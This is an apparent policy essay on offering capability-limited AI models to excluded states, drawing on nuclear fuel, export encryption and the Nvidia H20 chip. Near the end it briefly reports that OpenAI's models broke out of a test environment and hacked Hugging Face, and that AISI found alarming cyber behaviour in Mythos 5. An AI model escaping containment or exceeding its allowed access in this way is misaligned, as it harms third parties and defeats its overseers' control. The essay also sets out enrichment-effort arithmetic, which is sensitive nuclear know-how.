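OpenAI had been more open to European users earlier in the year. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that OpenAI was expanding EU access while Anthropic withheld Mythos. The European Commission said it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for computer security.

A security model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber specialises in a dangerous field, so its safety depends heavily on who may use it. The same is true of Mythos 5. With Fable 5, the provider instead holds back the model's security skills and offers it to almost everyone. A government that mainly wants better public services would do well with Fable 5, but its cyber defence agency would need something like GPT-5.5-Cyber or Mythos 5 and would have to earn the provider's trust.

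### Repairable limits and fixed ones

Anthropic tightened a filter in June and loosened others in August and September, and users received each change without doing anything. If it had given a state the weights, it could have sent a corrected model later, but the state could have kept the old one, and anyone planning misuse would have had good reason to keep it.

A hosted model's full abilities remain in its weights on Anthropic's computers, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filters. A model trained on filtered data would still lack some dangerous knowledge if someone stole it. A provider could use both methods, but it would then have a weaker model to offer trusted biologists.

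The US government denied foreigners access for 18 days, even though the limit could be repaired. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the same government would approve giving other states the weights of a comparable model. Politics may have played a part, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). But the administration also had OpenAI restrict its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, which suggests that the government's caution extended beyond Anthropic.

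The order also did not cover Anthropic's other models, so foreigners could keep using Opus 4.8, the model that answered Fable 5's blocked requests. The government was therefore willing to let a slightly weaker general model stay available abroad, as long as an American company ran it. That gives some support to sharing older versions, but only as a service that Washington can interrupt. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

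The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person on military-intelligence grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model. The user never sees the weights, and US regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay points out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

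According to the same essay, giving a foreigner the weights probably does count as releasing the technology. The US government would therefore have clearer legal grounds to intervene if a US company wanted to share a limited model as a file than it had when Anthropic hosted Fable 5, but it would have to act before the transfer.

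## Earlier technologies shared in restricted form

Governments have shared limited versions of dangerous technologies before. In the 1950s the United States offered other countries research reactors with fuel too dilute for a bomb, and in the 1990s it let American companies sell encryption abroad if it was weak enough to break. Both arrangements lasted long enough to show whether the limits held and whether recipients accepted them.

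### Atoms for Peace and the right to peaceful use

The nuclear offer began with *Atoms for Peace*, US President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly (Eisenhower, 1953). He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their stocks of uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and especially electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower expected nuclear knowledge to reach other countries eventually, possibly all of them. He also thought it an advantage that the plan could start before governments had agreed on a worldwide inspection system.

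The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of this speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* separates countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and calls for members to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible.

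Article IV doesn't list the activities that count as peaceful. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country can exercise its right and come close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It would keep everything its engineers had learned, which is the kind of defection O'Keefe worries about with shared weights.

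### A reactor supplied for peaceful purposes

India never signed the treaty, and Canada had supplied its CIRUS research reactor before the treaty existed. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which a country can chemically separate from the used fuel and build into a bomb. A 40-megawatt reactor of this type, the size of CIRUS, makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year (National Academies, *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors*, 2016), which is enough for at least one weapon.

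On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor and the heavy water as weak. Canada's agreement, which the scholars Abraham and Ramana quote, required India to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which engineers then hoped to use for digging and mining.

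The two governments had known for years that they interpreted the promise differently. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of the test, recalled that the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium; India disagreed. Schneider found no deceit in Indian officials' public statements, since they had openly said they were studying such explosions. Article V of the treaty even promised other countries a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, although it left the explosives with the nuclear powers.

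CIRUS was a complete reactor supplied with a condition, much like a full AI model shared under a licence. The condition failed because the recipient interpreted it in its own favour, without having to defeat any technical limit.

Outside monitoring didn't make up for the weak terms. Around 1970, Canadian officials noticed that India had stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In August 1972, US intelligence agencies estimated that the chances India had decided to test were "roughly even". They then paid less attention to the subject, and the test surprised them. Canada responded to the test by cutting off fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep India's friendship, supplied India instead. CIRUS ran until 2010, according to the National Security Archive.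 A holder of frontier AI that threatened to stop sending updates would have the same difficulty if a rival were willing to supply the recipient instead.

### Fuel too weak for a bomb

The fuel that the United States first offered for foreign research reactors is a closer match to a capability-limited model. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or above. Bomb makers prefer more than 90%, because a bare sphere of about 50 kilograms can then sustain an explosive chain reaction. At lower enrichment, the amount needed rises steeply.

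The National Academies point out that no sharp boundary exists at 20% enrichment. American officials adopted the figure in 1954, and later analysis supported it because fuel with less uranium-235 is harder to turn into a uranium bomb but produces more plutonium inside the reactor. A 40-megawatt reactor running on weapon-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams of plutonium a year, but it needs about 30 kilograms of that uranium as fresh fuel. Enrichment of around 20% makes both routes to a weapon about as unattractive as a designer can make them.

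In 1955, the United States offered foreign countries reactors that ran on uranium enriched to 20%, while its own research reactors typically used weapon-grade uranium. In 1958, it also began exporting highly enriched fuel, mainly because it made the reactors perform better. The Soviet Union likewise kept weapon-grade fuel for itself. It too had a less enriched fuel that worked, but moved to supplying foreign reactors with more dangerous uranium, enriched to as much as 80%, because it performed better.

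In 1978 the United States began converting reactors back to low-enriched fuel. Uranium enriched to 20% contains much less uranium-235 per kilogram than the 90% enriched uranium these reactors were designed for, so engineers have to fit about 4.5 times as much uranium into the same space. They therefore developed denser fuels, first with uranium silicide and more recently with a uranium-molybdenum alloy.

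Converting a reactor can take a lot of work. *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from NNSA, the US agency that runs the conversion programme, describes a new fuel for two experimental cores at Japan's Kyoto University. South Korea's atomic research institute made the alloy powder, a French company turned it into fuel, and the whole effort took about a decade. The university had paused operations in 2021 and still needed its regulator's approval to resume. The converted facility can test more kinds of fuel than before, which makes conversion much more attractive than if it had weakened the reactor.

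### How many reactors converted

By December 2025, NNSA had counted 111 conversions or confirmed shutdowns since 1978. Fewer reactors than that accepted weaker fuel, partly because the count includes shutdowns. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* reports that an earlier total of 109 included five plants that make medical isotopes. The two latest entries on the list are different cores at the same Kyoto facility.

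Many of the others closed. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* separately reports that 71 reactors had converted, 28 had shut down, and 72 still used highly enriched fuel, often for scientific reasons. In 2005, American officials planned to deal with 105 reactors by 2014. By 2014, they had extended the list to 200 reactors and the deadline to 2035. Many of the remaining reactors have unusual designs and demanding uses that no approved low-enriched fuel can yet serve.

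Operators thus accepted the limited version fairly readily if it did the same job and otherwise resisted it. The suppliers' conduct probably mattered too. The American programme at first covered only foreign reactors and added domestic ones by the mid-1980s, but in 2016 the United States and Russia were still supplying some customers with weapon-grade uranium.

The limit itself is easier to undo than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, using this formula:

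work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium but about 18 from 20% fuel. A supplier of 20% fuel has therefore already done nine-tenths of the work the recipient would need to reach 90%.

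A state with an enrichment plant would need little effort to enrich the fuel for use in a bomb, and the National Academies say it could do so very quickly, even in a small undeclared plant. A terrorist group that stole the same fuel would have no practical way to enrich it. The main purpose of the conversion programme is to make a bomb so difficult to build that perhaps only states could do it. Data filtering gives AI models similar protection.

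### Guaranteed fuel in exchange for a promise

A country that buys reactor fuel abroad may want its own enrichment plant in case the seller cuts it off. Suppliers have tried to remove that motive by guaranteeing fuel. In February 2004, US President George W. Bush proposed a guarantee for countries that would "renounce" enrichment and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel). Horner and Meier report in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that many potential recipients complained and that US officials eventually dropped the wording.

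The suspicion remained in June 2009, when the IAEA's 35-member board considered two plans for reserves of low-enriched uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, stressed that no country would give up any right by supporting a reserve or taking fuel from it. Several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, still feared that they would have to surrender rights, and the board postponed a decision. Brazil's ambassador objected that nobody should view the exercise of an inalienable right with suspicion. Every proposal had come from a current or potential supplier, which probably added to the distrust.

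Russia forced a vote on its own plan that November. The board doesn't publish its tallies, but a diplomat gave Horner the result (*IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*). Twenty-three members voted in favour, including Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Mongolia. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, India, Kenya and Turkey abstained, and one member was absent. Egypt and Malaysia, unlike Brazil and Pakistan, had no enrichment plants, so at least some opponents were defending an option they had not used. The objectors said the arrangement could erode their rights under Article IV, even though the resolution stated that it would not affect those rights.

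The Russian reserve holds 120 tonnes of uranium, enough to run a typical power reactor for several years. If a country's supply fails for reasons other than its own violations, Russia transfers fuel to the IAEA, which immediately passes it on. The recipient must have opened all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The IAEA later set up its own reserve in Kazakhstan, inaugurated in August 2017, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Its conditions are similar, and Arms Control Today (2015) reports that the reserve does not limit a country's choices about enrichment.

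Suppliers therefore won approval for guaranteed fuel after they had stopped asking countries to give up enrichment in return. They can still hope that a reliable supply makes enrichment less attractive, but a country may use the reserve and also build its own enrichment plant. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to trade limited AI models for a promise not to develop stronger ones.

For AI, the mechanism of multilateral nuclear fuel arrangements may be more useful than the bargain behind them. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) recommends that such arrangements have clear eligibility criteria, leave no room for political manipulation and avoid creating a supplier monopoly. An AI holder could follow this advice by depositing updated weights with an international body, which would release them to recipients if the holder cut off supply for political reasons.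 Recipients would then have less to fear from a dispute with the holder. The holder would give up some control, but only over versions it had already agreed to share.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian officials' objections went beyond the terms of any one offer. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998), they have called the non-proliferation system a form of apartheid since the late 1960s, when governments were negotiating the treaty. The best-known version of this argument is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), which defended India's tests of five more devices in May 1998. Singh was then an adviser to India's prime minister.

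Singh asked why nuclear deterrence should be legitimate for the five recognised nuclear powers and dangerous for India, which had fought wars with China and Pakistan. Many other countries without the bomb were under an ally's nuclear protection, but India was not. In 1995, the treaty's members had extended it indefinitely, which in Singh's view made the division permanent. India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. Singh also insisted that India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 had broken no agreement, though Canada and the United States would have disputed this for the 1974 test.

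Singh was defending his own government's bomb, and Pakistan's tests later the same month gave little reason to think India had made the region safer. But his complaint about unequal status doesn't depend on whether it had. The complaint was about weapons and rank, so more generous terms for fuel or reactors would not have resolved it. Similarly, a country might refuse a filtered AI model that did everything its hospitals needed if it saw the model as a sign of permanent second-class status.

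### Encryption for export

American encryption rules in the 1990s created a limited version of ordinary software. Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros called bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Americans could use web browsers with 128-bit keys, but for much of the decade the rules generally held the versions for export to 40 bits:

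2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible keys

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys

A thousand computers, each testing a million keys a second, would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes but would need roughly 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. The export limit was 512 bits for RSA, a different kind of encryption that browsers used to exchange those keys. By the end of the decade, a well-equipped attacker could factor numbers of that size.

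This technical limit was far more exact than anything available for AI, but it failed because buyers could replace the whole product. Strong encryption became freely available around the world, most famously in a program called PGP, whose author the US government investigated for exporting munitions (Solicitors Journal, 2026). A foreign bank had no reason to buy an American program that eavesdroppers could break when it could get a stronger one elsewhere. The rules put American companies at a disadvantage with no real gain in security, and people everywhere now routinely use encryption that would have been illegal to export.

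Reactor operators could accept weaker fuel because a well-designed reactor still did its job with it. Buyers of encryption wanted only secrecy, which the limit took away. Similarly, an AI model without virology knowledge would still be useful to a ministry of education, but it would lack what an institute that studies epidemics needs.

The weak version also stayed in use after Washington relaxed its rules around 2000, because many websites kept accepting export-grade keys so that old software could still connect. In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who could intercept a connection trick modern computers into using the old 512-bit keys. Americans were as exposed as anyone else. Hospitals or tax offices could similarly keep relying on old versions of a shared AI model long after attackers had learned their weaknesses.

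### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These technologies differ from AI weights in ways that affect both whether a limit lasts and how much influence the supplier keeps.

| | Reactor fuel | Export encryption | Limited AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector can measure | The percentage of uranium-235 | The number of bits in the key | Test scores, which vary with the format, the tools and any further training |
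| What someone needs to get round the limit | An enrichment plant | A stronger program from another source | Data, chips and skill for fine-tuning, or a stronger open-weight model |
| Whether the recipient needs new supplies | Yes, because a reactor uses up its fuel | No | Not to keep running the model, but it falls behind without updates |

Two rival inspectors testing the same uranium sample would get the same enrichment percentage, but there is no comparable measure for AI. Even the format of a test can change a model's score, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, and no score measures what a skilled person could do with the model. It might help a little that the 20% line for uranium was also a choice rather than a natural boundary. Governments could agree on a line for AI too, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

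An inspector can also weigh a country's uranium and notice if some is missing, but inspecting a file of model weights won't show whether someone has copied it, because copying leaves the file unchanged.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most direct case against the comparison and gives three reasons. First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium or plutonium that suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Third, owning even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

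The lack of a scarce ingredient matters most for limited models. The article describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get without them. A holder of frontier AI controls only its lead over the best open-weight model, which has recently been a matter of months. The argument about gradual value is less damaging, because a model somewhat behind the frontier can still translate and write software, whereas half a bomb is useless. AI may therefore suit sharing in limited form better than weapons technology does.

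*Solicitors Journal* gives two reasons why controls on AI might last longer than those on encryption. Companies offer their strongest models as a service, and running such a model usually takes a data centre. A holder that shares weights can no longer control access through a service, and if the model is small, recipients can run it without a data centre. The weights of a limited model are therefore closer to 1990s encryption than a hosted model is.

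Others accept many of these differences but still find the nuclear history useful. O'Keefe concedes that AI has many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and adds that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author credit Atoms for Peace with helping to create the IAEA and norms of cooperation, but say it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. They doubt that a similar bargain would work for AI while nobody can define a "weapons-grade" model or reliably verify that an advanced one is safe.

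One suggestion is to base agreements on what models can do. Under an "if-then commitment", developers may continue until an evaluation finds a dangerous ability that the parties have defined in advance, and then they must take agreed precautions. If the same approach applied to sharing, a holder could share any model that stayed below the agreed threshold after evaluators had tried to restore its missing abilities. Recipients would know the rule beforehand, and it could also bind the holder's own releases, which would partly answer Singh's complaint about double standards. The parties would still have to agree on how hard evaluators should try to restore those abilities.

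## Whether excluded states would accept limited models

A government that turns down a limited model can still download a free one, build its own, or do both. The offer is worth accepting only if its advantages over those alternatives outweigh its price and its other drawbacks, such as relying on a foreign supplier or appearing to settle for second best.

### Working out the choice

A state that accepts a limited model can normally keep its free models too, and use whichever is better at each job. One can write its choice as:

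gain = Σ_i w_i × max(0, L_i − F_i)

accept if gain > C + S

For each task i, w_i is how much the state cares about the task, L_i is how well the limited model does it, and F_i is how well the state could do it with free models and its own efforts. C is the burden of the conditions attached to the offer, and S is the harm from lost status and greater dependence.

Two hypothetical states, a low-income country and a middle power, receive the same offer. It includes weather and X-ray models adapted to local conditions, training for the staff who run them, and a general model that is slightly better than the free ones but bad at computer security because the holder removed those skills. The low-income country mainly wants help for farmers and clinics. The middle power already has good weather and health services and cares more about industry and cyber defence. The table gives each gain as weight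 × (score of the offer − score of what the state already has), with invented scores out of 10.

| Task | Low-income country | Middle power |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and farming | 4 × (7 − 3) = 16 | 1 × (7 − 6) = 1 |
| Clinics | 4 × (7 − 4) = 12 | 1 × (7 − 6) = 1 |
| General office and factory work | 1 × (7 − 6) = 1 | 4 × (7 − 6) = 4 |
| Cyber defence (offer scores 3, free model 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain | 29 | 6 |

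If the conditions and the lower status together amount to a loss of 10 for each state, the low-income country accepts and the middle power refuses. The middle power would accept if the general model scored 8 at cyber defence, which would raise its gain to 18. But the holder removed those skills because attackers could use them too.

Some conditions also reduce a recipient's gain. If the holder insists that recipients use only its models, the middle power has to replace its free security model with a worse one, which turns its gain of 6 into a loss of 2. It would refuse that offer even if it had no other objection. The low-income country's gain drops only from 29 to 27. Dennis and colleagues warn that such conditions, for example a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use the provider's cloud service, could stop a recipient from building its own abilities.

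The low-income country's large gain comes mostly from local adaptation and staff training. Good weather models are already free, so a model file without people to run it would add very little. A holder could easily overestimate how grateful such a country would be for the file alone.

The cost in status is the hardest part to estimate, and it depends partly on how the holder makes the offer.

### The H20, a chip weakened for export

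In 2025, China turned against the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Nvidia developed the chip to comply with US export limits, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The US government blocked its sale to China in April and allowed it again in July.

On 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States was selling China roughly its "fourth best" product and, according to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025), wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Quartz quotes him as wanting to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that China would keep buying.

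Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July over suspected security risks in the H20. In August, the Financial Times reported that three government agencies were discouraging companies from buying the chip because senior leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". The report relied on unnamed people who knew about the regulators' actions, according to *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by 'insulting' remarks from US official* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* explains that Lutnick's talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the opium trade.

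The insult probably sped up a policy that Beijing already wanted. Tom's Hardware reports that China was already telling data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from domestic manufacturers. Beijing's response to a better chip also suggests that wounded pride was only part of the explanation. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is considerably stronger than the H20. Four months later, Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had not sold any because Beijing wanted to keep investment focused on its own industry (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

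The American terms for the H200 were also unattractive. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a 25% tariff, testing in the United States before export, and a cap of half the quantity Nvidia shipped to American customers. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the family that includes the H200 in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the company gave no reason, so the halt can't count as another Chinese refusal.

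Chinese companies were much keener on Nvidia's chips than their government was. TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chips quicker than expected* (2025) reports that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were reluctant to give them up for weaker domestic ones, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model after having trouble training it on Huawei's chips. A limited AI model could divide a recipient state in the same way. Its hospitals might want the model while its industry ministry saw it as a threat to local developers.

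In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a more exact version of his idea. The US would sell China only chips marginally better than the best China could mass-produce, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The limit on chip quality would rise as Chinese chips improved, so if China stopped developing chips, the quality of those it could buy would stop rising too. Limited AI models would similarly be useful only in a narrow range above the free ones, and a state that received them on such terms would have good reason to keep developing its own.

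The Chinese government has continued to object to the controls themselves. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked in November 2026 about Trump's wish to sell China only less advanced chips, referred to China's existing position. He had set out that position days earlier, calling the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

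China is an extreme case. It has its own chip industry, a huge market and AI developers near the frontier, so it could refuse without serious harm. Few other excluded states could do the same. But its reaction shows that a government may turn down a useful product when it expects to have a domestic alternative soon, even if its companies want to import it.

### Allies in the second tier

Poland and the Baltic states had much less reason to suspect the United States, but they also objected when it gave them less than it gave other allies. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced AI chips they could import. CNAS's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* (2025) describes a top tier of 18 allies and partners with broad freedom to buy chips, a second tier containing most of the world, and a third of embargoed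 countries that could buy almost none. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the rule would also have been the first US export control on model weights.

Washington put Poland in the second tier, although Poland was buying F-35 fighter jets and was one of the biggest customers for US arms. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects the Polish reactions. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was in the "second basket", outside the group of countries Washington trusted most. The digital ministry called the decision incomprehensible and said nobody had consulted it. The founder of a Polish AI company suggested this might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

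Estonia called the US decision to curb AI chip exports "thoughtless and harmful", according to SpaceDaily's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025). The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned that the decision could divide the EU's single market and undermine the three countries' AI industries. The European Commission also protested, arguing in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

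Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) puts Poland's cap on U.S. AI chips at 50,000, with an option to double it. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 50,000 chips could in principle repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in under two days. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the G7 countries other than the United States had combined computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. Poland was therefore unlikely to reach its cap soon, so much of the anger must have been about something else.

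The objection was partly practical. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, said public purchasing and long-term planning were difficult because a new US administration might change the restrictions. Fortune (2025) notes that the affected countries could raise their caps only by negotiating with Washington.

But a lot of it was about rank. Polskie Radio complained in a headline that the rule placed Poland alongside Mongolia and Nigeria. Nigerians could reasonably have been offended by both the headline and the rule.

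Piotr Sankowski, a professor at the University of Warsaw, made the objection that applies most directly to limited models. The US government had said its caps would leave enough American technology for foreign governments, medical providers and local businesses. Sankowski took this to mean that second-tier countries could have ordinary applications but should forget about developing the most advanced AI themselves. Holders tend to describe limited models similarly, as enough for hospitals and public services, and a country with good computer scientists may draw the same conclusion.

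Second-tier countries could also look elsewhere. Muzikarova (2025) warned that Central and Eastern Europeans who couldn't rely on America might turn to China. DeepSeek's rise in the same weeks made this more plausible.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2025), officially accepted that ranking countries would damage diplomatic relations, saying the rule would have downgraded dozens of them to "second-tier status". The administration also had business reasons for opposing the rule, including the burden on companies, so the allies' protests may not have decided the matter.

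### Responses to the cut-off of June 2026

The protests over the diffusion rule concerned chips that countries had not yet bought, but in June 2026 the United States interrupted foreign access to models that people were already using, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, reports that Canadians took the order both as a sign that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign frontier models and as a warning about relying on American technology. A country that wants guaranteed access might accept a limited model it could keep, while one that wants independence would spend the money on developing its own. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so his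 statement also promoted his company.

A columnist for India's Business Standard asked whether such restrictions reflected genuine security fears or economic nationalism, since most past trade restrictions justified by security had turned out to be protectionist. The column also reported that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Chinese restrictions could change an excluded state's choice more than the American order did, because many of the strongest free models are Chinese. In the example above, if the free model's score for general office and factory work fell from 6 to 4, the middle power's total gain from the offer would rise from 6 to 14, enough for it to accept.

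The United States has since made another kind of hosted access harder. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a US rule of 16 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The president of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". A state that rents computing to run its own copy of a model could similarly lose the ability to run it.

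These complaints all come from countries with AI industries or advanced security services to protect, so they are little evidence of how a government that mainly wants crop advice and X-ray screening would respond. The past actions of such governments are a better guide. The foreign origin of the models behind India's monsoon messages doesn't seem to have been an obstacle, but India could choose among several models, so it wasn't relying on one supplier's goodwill.

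African governments split over Russia's nuclear fuel reserve in 2009, which also suggests that poorer countries don't share a single view. Egypt voted against the reserve despite having no enrichment plant to protect. A low-income country could similarly refuse an offer of limited AI models in order to keep open an option it can't yet afford to use, especially if it sees the offer as a new form of what Indian officials called "nuclear apartheid".

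### Useful tools now or a say over the technology

Some researchers argue that excluded states should ask for more than access. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write from Sweden, which cannot build frontier models on its own. They point out that the strongest cyber model available to Europe belongs to a private company and that a foreign government can withdraw it. They add that Europe has no influence over how the company trains the model, tests it or decides how fast to proceed.

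Their examples of the safety problem come from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. AISI also found alarming behaviour in Mythos 5 during cyber testing. Access to these models would not have helped a European government prevent either problem, because the relevant decisions came earlier, when the developers chose which behaviour to reward and how to contain the tests.

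A limited model that a state can keep solves much of the first problem because nobody can switch it off from abroad, although updates may stop. It does not solve the second problem if the frontier developer carries on as before, since an accident with the developer's strongest model could harm countries that never used it.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle powers build frontier models together. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues, who include Hatz, compares this with three other routes. Importing closed models gives a state good performance, but the supplier can withdraw access. Open-weight models are cheap and reduce dependence, but they are behind the frontier, and security agencies may eventually stop their release. Separate national projects each buy the same expensive equipment. Abecassis and colleagues think only a partnership could reach the frontier, protect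 its members' sovereignty and remain affordable.

A limited model kept by the recipient would fall between the first two routes. It could be somewhat better than a free model, and the supplier could not take it back. The *Blueprint* doesn't consider this option, so its claim that a partnership is the only acceptable choice is too strong for states that mainly need a few services. But its objection that licences restrict military and other uses would still apply.

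The partnership itself is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and its computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing power as America and will probably remain far behind until at least 2030. They hope that members can train one model across data centres in several countries, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising techniques at the scale of the largest models. A low-income country couldn't pay a meaningful share of these costs and might have no more influence over a European-led project than over an American one.

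One could reply that useful tools now are worth more than equal standing later. Suppose a limited model brings a country one unit of benefit a year starting now, while a partnership brings two units a year starting in five years. Both would have delivered the same total after ten years, but only the limited model would have helped diagnose patients during the first five. If the partnership took eight years to start, the limited model would stay ahead until year sixteen.

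A country can usually accept a limited model and still pursue a frontier project of its own. An X-ray model, for example, takes up hardly any of the money or chips that a frontier project would need. The two conflict if the giver asks for a promise not to build competing models, or if the government comes to treat the gift as a substitute for training its own engineers. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country can end up more vulnerable than before if it plans its services around promised benefits and the giver then withdraws them. Having its own copy of the model reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

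An excluded state has a strong case for accepting a model that does a narrow job if it gives up nothing else in return. A middle power would have good reason to hesitate over a general model that comes with a promise attached.

### How a recipient could check what it received

A recipient also has to worry that the model might contain something its developer hasn't disclosed. China raised a similar worry about Nvidia's H20 chip. According to the Chinese regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, which are hidden ways to access or control them.

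teiss' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reports that a commentary on a *People's Daily* social media account then demanded "convincing security proofs". China Media Project disputes that the newspaper itself criticised Nvidia, so the commentary may carry less official weight than many reports implied. Nvidia would probably have struggled to provide such proof anyway, since testing can reveal a backdoor but can't easily rule one out.

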